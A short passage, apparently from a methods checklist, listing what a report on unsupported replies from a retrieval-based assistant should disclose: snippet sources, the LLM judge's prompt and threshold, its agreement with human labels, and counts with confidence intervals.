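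- where the snippets came from, how long they were, and how often they lacked the information the user wanted
- the exact judge model, its full prompt and its threshold, since *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* argues that a restructured prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity against human labels, how many replies of each kind people labelled, how they chose them and how well the raters agreed
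- the denominator, with counts and an interval: for example, "an estimated 139 of 1,000 replies were unsupported (95 percent interval 66 to 212), or about 20 percent of the 700 that asserted something checkable".
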